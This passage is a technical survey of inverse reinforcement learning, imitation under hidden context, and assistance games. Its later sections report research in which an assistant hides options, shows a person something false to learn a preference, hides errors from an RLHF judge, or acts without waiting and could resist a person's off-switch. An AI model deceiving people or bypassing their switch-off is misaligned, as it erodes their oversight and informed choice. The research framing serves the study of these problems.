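If the uninformativeness is too high, the learner needs a different kind of evidence. For reward shaping, the best evidence is the same person's behaviour in a second environment. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ enough. For example, when the ferry is broken, the traveller in the north boards on 27% of days, which shows that boarding is worth 1 less than staying when both lead to the same place. Together with the original frequencies, this rules out every reward in the ferry table except the true one, though a constant could still be added to all four numbers. This inference requires the traveller to know that the ferry is broken. Otherwise, the learner will mistake the traveller's ignorance for a preference for boarding.

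Observing several experts can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Yao and colleagues (2024) that experts with different planning horizons reveal both the reward and the discount factor. However, the experts have to want the same thing. Mixture models for multiple intentions exist because people often want different things.

A learner can separate people's beliefs from their preferences by asking how likely they think rain is, or by changing what they know, as the forecast did. Asking is easier, but the belief people report may not be the one they act on.

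Sometimes the learner already knows the reward and can infer the beliefs instead. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred how professional tennis players think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. They assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, restricted the form that the beliefs could take, and worked out the beliefs from the directions players chose at each score. Similarly, in the umbrella example, a learner who knows that getting wet has a reward of −20 can infer that someone who carries the umbrella on 73% of days believes the chance of rain is 0.1.

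| Evidence | Ambiguity it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| More records of the same kind | Chance errors in the frequencies | All the ambiguities below |
| A known reward for one action in each state | Reward shaping | Whether that reward is right |
| The same person in a sufficiently different environment | Reward shaping, up to a constant | Whether the person understood the change |
| Experts with different planning horizons | Reward or discount factor | Whether they want the same thing |
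| Stated beliefs | Belief or cost | Whether people act on the beliefs they state |
| New information, such as a forecast | Belief or cost | How far people accept it |
| A known reward | What the person believes | Whether the person had other motives |
| Proxies for a hidden factor | The factor's effect on outcomes | How much the person values each outcome |
| Labelled examples of mistakes | Preference or bias, in similar cases | Cases unlike the examples, and whether the labels are right |

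Before doing any of this, the learner should check whether its prediction depends on the missing part of the reward. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that some kinds of prediction are safe even when the data do not identify the reward. Suppose the ferry is working and the fare rises from 1 to 2. The learner subtracts 1 from both ferry rewards, and all three rows of the ferry table then give the same prediction, that the traveller will leave the north on 80% of days. The shaping terms still cancel because they depend only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, which the new fare does not change. For the same reason, raising the fare as an experiment would not show which of the three rewards is the true one.

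## Acting on inferred preferences without the demonstrator's knowledge

A learner can know exactly what an expert wants and still do badly by acting as the expert does. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, give the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by watching people. A person reaches for a fruit that looks ripe, feels it, and leaves it on the branch if it is too hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so if it picks everything that looks ripe from one side, it will pick a lot of unripe fruit. It should look at doubtful fruit from several sides, but people don't demonstrate this because they can feel the fruit instead. The imitation gap is the loss a learner suffers by copying an expert who knew something the learner does not.

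Their Tiger-Treasure problem puts numbers on this loss. It keeps the payoffs of the Tiger problem (10 for the treasure, −100 for the tiger, −1 for listening), but the expert already knows where the tiger is and opens the right door at once. In the record, experts open each door half of the time. A learner that copies them opens a door at random, and since the reward arrives one step later, its expected return is

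γ(0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100) = −45γ.

If listening always gives the right answer, a learner that listens first and then opens the right door earns 10γ − 1. With γ = 0.9, copying earns −40.5 and listening first earns 8. (Discounting both from the same starting point lowers the 8 to 7.2, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

A learner that knew all the rewards could work this out by planning under its own uncertainty, but the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal them all. An expert who knows where the treasure is won't listen, whether the penalty for listening is 1 or 60. The learner should listen if the penalty is 1, but if it is 60, listening first yields −45.9 and the learner would do better to guess.

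### Inferring the reward, then planning to find out

Vuorio and colleagues assume that the hidden context θ changes what actions do, but that everyone wants the same thing in every context. The learner has demonstrations from several contexts and a simulator to practise in. Neither contains rewards or reveals θ.

The learner begins by inferring the reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights ω, and that experts choose by the softmax model:

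P(a | s, θ, ω) ∝ exp(Ψ(s, a, θ)·ω / α).

Ψ is the discounted total of each feature after taking action a in context θ, and α sets how noisy the choices are. The learner infers each expert's context from the trajectory, then looks for weights ω that make the actions sensible for someone who knew that context. The result is a probability distribution over ω.

A learner that doesn't infer the context can get an expert's preference backwards. In one test, experts were heading for a state worth 2 and preferred a route with no penalty to one with a penalty of 1, but the penalty-free route was usually unavailable. A learner that averaged over the contexts had to fit a reward to the experts' usual choice of the penalized route, and that reward led to a worse policy. When the learner inferred the context first, its policy did as well as one trained on the true reward.

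Next, the analyst adds information that the demonstrations lack. The learner rescales the inferred rewards to a chosen range, which is −100 to 10 in Tiger-Treasure. The analyst lists the states in which the learner can explore and gives them a reward of k times the maximum reward, with a prior distribution over k. The true reward for listening is −1, which corresponds to k = −0.1, while a k close to 1 makes listening almost as good as finding the treasure.

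Finally, the learner plans by starting with a prior belief about θ, updating it after every transition, and looking for the policy with the highest expected return given that belief. If listening is unreliable, the learner weighs the penalty for listening again against the lower risk of meeting the tiger.

In Tiger-Treasure with noisy listening, the learner listened more and found the treasure more often as the mean of k rose towards 1. At exactly 1, it kept listening and never opened a door. Vuorio and colleagues also tried a grid world in which the learner saw only an image of the map. With a suitable k, it did about as well as a learner trained on a hand-written reward. Without the prior on k, it began by choosing a door at random. The learner explored too much when k was too high and too little when k was too low, but a range of values in between worked well.

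This result depends heavily on the prior. Vuorio and colleagues say that the problem has no solution without some information about the cost of exploring, which their method represents as a single number. The learner never observes a reward while it acts, so it cannot correct its estimate of k, and the planner uses only the mean of the prior. The analyst also chooses the size of the tiger penalty, because an expert who never meets the tiger shows that the treasure is better, but not by how much.

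Once the learner knows the context, the demonstrations show it where to go, which may be most of what it needs to learn in a large task. An analyst who is unsure about k can try several plausible values and see whether the plan changes. It is harder to say in advance which states are safe to explore, and the experiments assumed these were known. The experiments also inferred the context exactly, whereas a larger problem would require an approximation.

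### When a hidden cause makes copying unsafe

Unlike the learner in Tiger-Treasure, the learner in the driving example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* cannot find out what the expert knew, because its drone footage doesn't show the front car's tail light. The front car slows down half the time. The human driver, who sees the light, brakes when the front car slows and accelerates when it doesn't, and so always keeps the right distance.

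Copying the driver means braking at random half of the time, which gives the right distance only half of the time. Ordinary IRL does no better, even if it correctly infers that the driver wants to keep the right distance. In the footage, the distance is always right whether the driver brakes or accelerates, so the learner wrongly concludes that both actions always work and that any policy will match the driver. If it always accelerates, it gets the distance wrong whenever the front car slows. No policy that ignores the tail light can be right more than half of the time, so a better algorithm would not help.

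Some hidden influences do less harm. In another version of the example, accelerating is always right, but the driver does it only 90% of the time. Whatever causes the mistakes affects the distance only through the driver's action. Copying then does exactly as well as the driver, and IRL does better if it is given the fact that a larger distance is better, because it avoids the driver's mistakes.

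The *Introduction* gives a general test for when copying is safe, the imitation backdoor condition. The analyst draws a diagram of which variables affect which, including the hidden ones, and chooses the recorded variables that the learner will use for each action. Copying matches the expert's performance, whatever the reward, if every action meets one of these requirements:

- the chosen variables account for every link between the expert's action and the outcome except the effect of the action itself;
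- the action no longer affects the outcome once the learner's later actions are in place.

The tail light violates the first requirement because it links braking to distance, and nothing on record accounts for that link. The second requirement allows a learner to get a doctor's first dose wrong if, for example, the outcome depends only on the second dose and the learner can choose that dose correctly from a recorded test that the first dose doesn't affect. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) provides an efficient algorithm that checks whether imitation is possible over a series of actions and finds the policy for each action. Its motivating example is a driver who reacts to car horns but is recorded in a dataset that contains only images.

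If the learner is allowed to use everything recorded before each action and still no choice of variables passes the test, copying is not guaranteed to match the expert's performance. Every copied policy does worse than the expert in some environment that fits the diagram. The diagram alone isn't enough to tell whether the real environment is one of these.

Giving the learner more variables can also make copying worse. A recorded variable may depend both on something the expert responded to and on a separate cause of the outcome. If the learner uses that variable, its actions become correlated with the separate cause, although the expert's were not. In simulations with 10,000 random models for each diagram, using all the recorded variables raised the average gap in one diagram from 0.04% to 0.13%. In another, where an early action had a hidden cause, choosing the variables by the backdoor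 condition reduced the gap from about 0.26% to 0.04%. These differences are small, partly because they average over many models, and they don't show how large the loss would be in a particular application.

Causal IRL adds knowledge about what the reward could be. It looks for a policy π that solves

minimise over π: max over R of (expert's expected reward − expected reward of π).

If the result is zero or less, the policy does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the set, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true one. To calculate the second term, the learner must be able to work out the effects of its own policy from the record. A stricter form of the backdoor condition, which removes every unnecessary input, guarantees that it can. In a simulation that met the condition, causal IRL outperformed the expert because the researchers had specified that two features of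 the outcome were desirable. Copying with the right inputs matched the expert, and the ordinary versions of both methods did worse than the expert. The drone footage fails the condition, so the analyst knows before any training that the learner needs to see the tail light.

### Noise that the expert never saw

Some hidden influences, such as operating costs in the airline example, affect the recorded actions without the expert's knowledge. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) uses older history to separate these from influences the expert did know about, such as the season.

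Suppose the staff raise this week's fare by 50 cents for every dollar that last week's fare was above normal. Fuel costs add the same amount to both weeks' fares and account for half of the variance in last week's. A learner that predicts this week's fare from last week's will estimate an increase of a full dollar for every extra dollar last week, because both fares include the same fuel costs. Now suppose the learner also has fares from two months ago, which predict the other half of the variance in last week's fare but are unrelated to current fuel costs. When the older fares predict that last week's fare was a dollar higher, this week's fare is only 50 cents higher on average, which matches the staff's rule. The older fares are an instrument, a variable that is related to the learner's input (last week's fare) but not to the noise (fuel costs).

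In general, the learner looks for a policy π_h that satisfies

E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where hₜ is the history up to now and hₜ₋ₖ is the history up to k steps ago. The target π_h(hₜ) is the expert's average action given the history. The learner trains one model to generate recent histories from older ones, then trains the policy to predict the actions that go with the generated histories.

This works if the noise adds to the expert's chosen action and if noise terms k steps apart are independent. The second assumption is hard to check from the data, so the analyst has to judge how long a disturbance lasts. Overestimating k is safe in principle, but it weakens the instrument because older history predicts the present less well.

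Shao proves that over T steps the imitation gap is at most

T²(cνε + 2δ).

Here ε is the learning error, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and c measures how strongly errors in the learner's actions can change the noisy outcome. More data can reduce ε, but it doesn't affect δ, which measures how much of the expert's knowledge the history fails to reveal.

The experiments included simulations of a ticket market and three walking robots. The robots' expert knew a target speed that changed during each episode, and a wind-like disturbance pushed the robots. The new method came closest to the expert in all of these simulations. A method that corrected for the noise but ignored the expert's extra knowledge did less well. In the ticket market, where the seasons changed about every 30 steps, the advantage of using history almost disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps.

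This method removes the noise first but still copies the expert. In Tiger-Treasure, it would average the expert's two choices and open a door at random, because the history doesn't show where the tiger is until someone listens.

### When the context becomes clear along the way

Sometimes the learner discovers the context without trying to. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study learners that start an episode without knowing what the expert knew but can work it out from the history. Such a learner can eventually copy the expert successfully, but training it only on the expert's histories can make it fail.

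In a simple example, expert drivers know whether the road is icy. They drive slowly on ice and fast on a dry road, each 99% of the time. A learner that can't tell whether the road is icy starts at 50–50 and drives fast. The car skids, which is ten times as likely on ice. Because the learner chose its speed without knowing the road's condition, only the skid is evidence, and the correct odds in favour of a dry road are 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. If the learner instead treats its own fast driving as strong evidence of a dry road, as it would an expert's, it gets odds of 99 to 10 and is 91% sure that the road is dry. After driving fast and skidding once more, it is 99% sure.

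Swamy and colleagues call this repetition of past actions "latching". They prove that algorithms which train on histories produced by the learner's own policy handle such problems better, because they learn to recover from their own early mistakes. This training requires a simulator or another setting where mistakes do little harm. Vuorio and colleagues point out that it also assumes the learner doesn't have to discover new exploratory behaviour. That assumption holds for the icy road, where the car skids without any special effort from the learner, but not for the tiger problem, where the learner hears the tiger only if it chooses to listen.

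### Stating requirements and trying again

An analyst may know part of the goal even when the demonstrations leave it unclear. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) lets the analyst state that part in temporal logic, an approach the same researchers later extended. In the paper's maze test, the learner sees only the walls around it, so several squares look the same. The analyst adds a requirement that the learner avoid the trap squares with at least 90% probability.

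They compared learning from an expert who saw the whole maze with learning from one who saw only the walls. The two experts earned almost the same reward (48.22 and 47.83). Without the requirement, a learner that reacted only to its current observation earned 57% less when it learned from the expert with the full view. Giving it some memory reduced the loss to 18%. With the requirement, there was almost no loss.

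However, avoiding traps was already one of the three features in the reward, so the requirement gave the learner part of what it was supposed to infer. Such a requirement can still be useful. In Tiger-Treasure, requiring the learner to avoid the tiger with a probability of at least 90% would make it listen, and the analyst wouldn't have to choose a reward value for listening. If each signal were right 85% of the time, always acting on a single signal would not meet this requirement.

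Where mistakes are reversible, the learner can also try an action and see whether it works. *To Err is Robotic* (Du, Khazatsky et al., 2024) describes a hidden-parameter problem of this kind, in which a robot has to lift an object without knowing, for instance, that its handle is slippery. The demonstrations show how to lift many kinds of objects, but not how to find out which kind this one is.

Their method learns from the demonstrations how long an expert would need to finish from any given state. If the estimate drops only from 60 steps to 55 after the robot has taken 20 steps, the robot is making too little progress. It then backs off, records where it went wrong, and samples several new plans from its original policy. It picks the plan that stays farthest from its past failures.

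This raised average success rates by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on a real robot, though each real-robot result came from only 20 trials. Backing off at fixed intervals worked less well. In a test where an invisible obstacle blocked some of the grasps, a version that didn't avoid its earlier failures often retried the blocked grasps. Du and colleagues note that the robot cannot use a strategy missing from its original policy and needs a reliable way to back off. The method would therefore be no use when a wrong attempt can't be undone, such as opening a door with a tiger behind it.

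### Copy, replan or measure

The treatment example from the start, in which a quarter of patients need A but the record omits their blood pressures, shows a practitioner's options. An assistant that copies the record gives A to a random quarter of patients and treats 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them correctly. An assistant that infers the doctors' aim, and knows how common low blood pressure is, gives B to everybody and treats 75% correctly. If patients' responses appear early enough, it can also switch some of them to A. An assistant that measures blood pressure can choose the right treatment every time. If switching isn't possible, measuring is worthwhile whenever its burden is less than a quarter of the harm from a wrong treatment.

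| Choice | When it makes sense | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The recorded variables pass the backdoor test, or the context soon becomes clear | The learner predicts the expert's actions well from old records but does badly when it acts, repeats its own mistakes, or varies its actions at random where the expert had a reason |
| Infer and replan | The learner can discover the context safely, and plausible costs of exploring lead to similar plans | The learner explores endlessly or never explores, or its results fall well short of its own forecast |
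| Collect the missing variable | The learner can observe the variable whenever it has to act | The expert still acts differently in cases that now look identical, or the learner still does worse than the expert |

Performance below the forecast is especially informative, because a learner can fit the old data perfectly and still be wrong about what its actions do. In the driving example, ordinary IRL forecasts that it will achieve the right distance every time, but it does so only half of the time. A short trial in a simulator that includes the front car's behaviour would reveal this gap.

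Collecting the variable also fails if the learner has it only during training. Adding blood pressures to the old records would show why the doctors chose A for some patients, but an assistant that can't measure blood pressure couldn't tell which new patients need A.

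## Letting the learner ask, watch and help

An assistant that works alongside someone does not have to settle every doubt before it starts. It can watch what the person does next, ask a question, or begin with work that is useful whatever the person wants. An assistance game is a model of this situation. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward,

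R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ),

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ is the person's action and aᴬ is the assistant's. The parameter θ describes what the person wants and stays fixed. Only the person knows it, but both players know how likely each θ was at the start. The definition does not reward teaching or learning as such. Both pay off because the assistant can earn little of the shared reward without finding out something about θ.

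### The person as part of the environment

Suppose the assistant has a fixed model of how the person acts, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), such as a softmax. The person is then one more part of the environment, and the assistant's problem is a POMDP. The hidden state is θ, the person's actions are the observations, and the belief update is

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) b(θ).

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Shah and colleagues (2020). The update has the same form as in a hidden-parameter MDP, but the evidence comes from the person's choices rather than from how the world responds. Fern, Tadepalli and others described a similar problem in 2014, which they called a "hidden-goal MDP".

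For example, a robot has to load a paint sprayer with blue or green. The right colour is worth 10, the wrong one costs 10, and asking costs 1. If the robot is sure of a colour with probability p, loading it is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Asking first and then loading the right colour is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Loading without asking is worth the same at p = 0.95, so the robot should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. An unreliable answer is worth less, so if each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, the robot should stop asking once it is about 90% sure.

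The robot can also learn by watching. Suppose people reach towards the tin they want 80% of the time and towards the other tin 20% of the time. A robot that starts at 50–50 is 80% sure that the person wants the blue tin after one reach towards it, 94% sure after two and 98% sure after three. Asking a question is still slightly better than not asking after two reaches, but no longer after three.

Unlike a learner limited to old records, the robot can choose what to find out. Only facts that might change what it does are worth seeking. If both colours need the same primer, for example, it can apply the primer before it knows anything about the colour.

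### Recognising a new partner's type

In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) built such an assistant for a task in which a person refinishes the surface of a box held by an industrial robot. People like the box in different positions. Fifteen people showed what they wanted by directing the robot's moves as well as making their own. The researchers used expectation-maximization to sort the demonstrations into four types, according to whether the box went left or right and whether it ended up tilted and lowered. They then used IRL to find a reward for each type.

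The robot planned with a POMDP in which it could see the position of the box, and only the person's type was hidden. With 726 positions and four types, the model had 2,904 states. When someone new arrived, the robot watched their hand, updated its belief about their type, and moved the box accordingly.

The researchers analysed data from 30 new participants, who worked with this robot, with one whose rewards an expert had written by hand, and with one they directed by voice. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned rewards than when they directed it. They also found the robot with the learned rewards more responsive than the one with the expert's rewards, perhaps because the expert had grouped people only by where they finished.

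The evidence on speed is weaker. The task took 103 seconds on average with the learned rewards, 107 with voice control and 111 with the expert's rewards, and these differences were not statistically significant. A later analysis by working position found that the task was faster with the learned rewards than with voice control in two positions where people struggled to work out how to turn the box, but slower in a position where a few simple moves were enough. Some participants also said they preferred to be in control.

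### Helping to build a house

Everyday goals, unlike the four types above, are too numerous to list. Laidlaw and colleagues created a much larger test in the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the house closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes the house further from it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

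An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, barely helped. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks improved the results slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes in everything that has happened and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A tree search then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. When each algorithm helped the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house on average and the best version of PPO built 7%.

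The table compares it with two assistants based on common ways of training language models. One predicts the person's next action and takes it for them when confident, as code-completion tools do. The other has the same training and then learns to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
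| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections; for example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

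The imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, so more data might have narrowed the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, partly because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge in isolation. They suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user with a hidden task and another judging whether the chatbot has completed it. This would encourage the chatbot to ask clarifying questions, but the method's success would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real ones.

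### People who teach

AssistanceZero learns to respond to a fixed model of the person, but people may behave differently when they know that an assistant is trying to learn from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it can be suboptimal for a person in an assistance game to act as they would alone. The person may do better by giving up some reward now to make the goal clear, whereas ordinary IRL assumes that demonstrators don't do this. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that teaching in this way may be harder than giving a good demonstration, because the person has to think about both the task and how the robot learns.

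Finding the best pair of strategies is also a POMDP, but a different one from the assistant's problem above. In this one, a coordinator who does not know θ gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. With five actions and ten possible goals, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, such rules to consider at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by finding the person's best action for each goal separately, which is possible because the person knows θ. The method also works for people who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems it made solvable, the person taught, the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching, and the person did better as a result.

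Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study games in which a single action can teach the goal. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape, and two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

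Suppose the robot starts out 20% sure that the person wants the wide shape. Someone who wants it and ignores the robot will place their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start either way, so they do this half of the time. If the robot sees a block at the side and uses ordinary IRL, its probability for the wide shape becomes

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

and it puts the last block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts the last block at the side. Both routes lead to the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide one has no way to get it. The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below 1/3, however rational it assumes the person to be.

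If the robot expects the person to teach, it reasons one step further. Someone who wants the tall shape can make that clear by starting on top, so the robot concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies if every goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't reduce the reward. Their evidence that it works is a calculation for this example, and they did not test it with people.

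The robot that expects teaching does better than the ordinary one only if the person really is teaching. In that case it always builds the right shape, while the ordinary robot is wrong in 20% of cases. If people who want the tall shape start at the side half of the time, the robot that expects teaching is wrong in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases, and the ordinary one is still wrong in 20%. A robot that is unsure whether the person is teaching should treat a block at the side as a signal for the wide shape only if it puts the probability of teaching above 50%.

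Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this kind of worry by arguing that a robot that responds to signals gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. Someone who knows the convention can indeed get either shape, but a first-time user may have to build the wrong one to discover that there is a convention.

### When each side sees something the other does not

In the games above, both players see the state of the world and the person's goal is the only secret. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, allow each player to see only part of the state. After each pair of actions, the person receives an observation oᴴ and the assistant receives oᴬ, with probability

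O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ).

Each player chooses actions from their own history of observations and actions. They still share the reward, and still only the person knows θ.

A shared reward removes one reason to mislead people. An assistant trained by RLHF can gain by hiding an error from a judge who sees only the log, but the reward in an assistance game depends on what actually happened. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, the assistant tries to install software, which succeeds half of the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person does best not to run it, which is worth 0. With a log, they can choose to run it only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns on the log.

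Even so, an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person may do best by giving them less information. Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person more information. They found three reasons for an optimal assistant to take such actions.

One reason for an assistant to hide options is that it knows something it has no other way to communicate. Suppose five versions of a program are available, and only the assistant knows that just two of them will run on the person's machine. If the person picks from the full list, the choice works 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the other three, it always works. A person who knows why those versions are missing learns more from the short list than from the long one, so the policy of removing them is informative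 even though each deletion removes information. The assistant would not need to hide anything if its messages took no time or effort and the person always understood them, but real messages take time to read, and people misunderstand them.

The assistant may also interfere to learn a preference that it couldn't infer from the person's ordinary choices. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing, and the assistant will later have to decide whether to book them one with a graphics processor. If it makes one of today's computers appear to have a graphics processor, it can learn from the person's choice which kind they prefer. The assistant has no need to do this if the person can tell it their preference, or is willing to use today's choice as a code for it, though few people would think of using a code. This is the hardest of the three kinds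 of interference to defend, because the assistant shows the person something false.

The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary tells them which setting is better, and the full manual also tells them by how much. With the summary, they compare an expected value of 4 with 0. Under the softmax model, they choose the better setting with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%, and earn

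0.982 × 4 ≈ 3.93.

With the manual, they compare 1 with 0 half of the time and choose correctly in 73.1% of those cases. The other half of the time they compare 7 with 0 and choose correctly in 99.9%. On average they earn

0.5 × 0.731 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.999 × 7 ≈ 3.86.

So the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual, even though neither side has any private information. This result depends on the softmax model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If someone's mistakes come from tiredness and are equally common whatever the stakes, withholding the manual doesn't help.

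In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both between 0 and 1. The person sees one quality of every product, the assistant sees the other quality of two products, and the assistant can hide products from the person. If the person chooses almost at random, hiding all but the most promising product raises the average value from 1 to about 1.21. If the person always picks the product that scores highest on the quality they see, they average 1.33 when nothing is hidden, and hiding four products would lower this to 1.21. An assistant with no private information had no reason to hide anything.

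Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world. Users of a real assistant would rarely know its policy that well. A user who did not know the assistant had shortened the list might conclude that the missing versions no longer exist.

### Whether the assistant lets the person switch it off

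Private information also affects whether an assistant should leave the final decision to the person. In the original off-switch game, from 2017, the person knows whether they want the assistant to take an action, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant does best to wait and let the person approve the action or switch the assistant off. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that waiting may no longer be best when the assistant also knows something the person doesn't.

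In their example, the assistant has some code for deleting files. It knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the person knows which version they have. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely. Code for the old version is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Code for the new version is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. Not running the code is worth 0.

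If the assistant always waits, the person should approve only on the new system, and the average value is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This works better because a mistake with old-version code does little harm, and the person can tell from the assistant's waiting that the code is for the new version. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could leave every decision to them, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

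Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always waiting if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, the best assistant may wait less often when the person has more information, or when the assistant can send a few more messages but still too few to report everything it has seen. More information lets the two coordinate in new ways, and the best of these may require the assistant to act without asking.

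These results concern a single decision by a rational person who loses nothing by giving feedback. They also assume that the payoff includes everything the person cares about. If it does not, an assistant following the strategy with the highest payoff may prevent the person from switching it off when they have a good reason to.

### What interaction does not repair

Being present doesn't help an assistant that misunderstands what it sees. In the paint example, suppose the blue tin is closer, and some people reach towards it 80% of the time out of habit, whichever colour they want. After seeing one of them reach towards it three times, the robot is 98% sure that the person wants blue. It expects to earn 9.7, but will earn 0 on average if people with this habit are equally likely to want either colour. Different combinations of beliefs and rewards can also lead to the same behaviour, even when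 the assistant is in the room.

The Minecraft experiments show how much the model of the person matters. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Those that only maximised the reward predicted real players badly and built much faster than real players did, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. Models that imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The best of these finished 41% of the house in ten minutes, while real players finished 80%. Combining imitation with planning raised this to 75% and produced the best assistants.

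An assistant also cannot discover a goal to which it initially gives zero probability, because nothing the person does can raise that probability. If the person wants grey paint and the robot asks "Blue or green?", either answer will make it confident of a colour the person does not want. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot would treat someone with a fifth preference as one of its four types. The Minecraft assistant allows for far more goals, but the participants' houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the study did not test it on an unfamiliar kind of building.

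Planning also takes a lot of computation. If both players have private observations, finding the best pair of strategies is NEXP-hard, which probably makes it harder than solving an ordinary POMDP. Approximations may still work well, as AssistanceZero does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a game the two players repeat many times. It measures performance by "assistance regret", the difference between the reward the pair earn and the reward the best joint strategy in hindsight would have earned.

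One remedy is for the assistant to consider more hypotheses, including ones about how the person behaves. This works in the paint example. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that the person reaches for the nearer tin out of habit. After three reaches towards the blue tin, it is only 90% sure that the person wants blue. Loading blue is worth 8 and asking is worth 9, so it asks. More watching would not change this, because the robot's confidence cannot rise above 91% however often the person reaches for the blue tin. For someone without the habit, the question wastes about 0.7. But if the person also tends to say yes to whichever colour the robot mentions first, the answer could mislead the robot just as the reaches did, and it would need another hypothesis to allow for that.

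Unknown goals are harder to allow for. Suppose the robot gives a 1% probability to "some other colour" and expects a person who wants one to reach towards both tins equally often. If it only watches and the reaches are evenly split, this probability rises to 47% after 20 reaches and 89% after 30. The robot then has good evidence that it should load neither blue nor green, but no evidence about what to load instead. Asking "Which colour?" would be much quicker, if the robot can understand an answer that was not on its list.

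Every added hypothesis also makes planning harder. For the coordinator who gives the person a rule, each new goal multiplies the number of possible rules by the number of actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's shortcut stops working if there are more goals than signals. Their builder can place a block only at the side or on top, so with a third possible shape, at least two shapes would share a signal.
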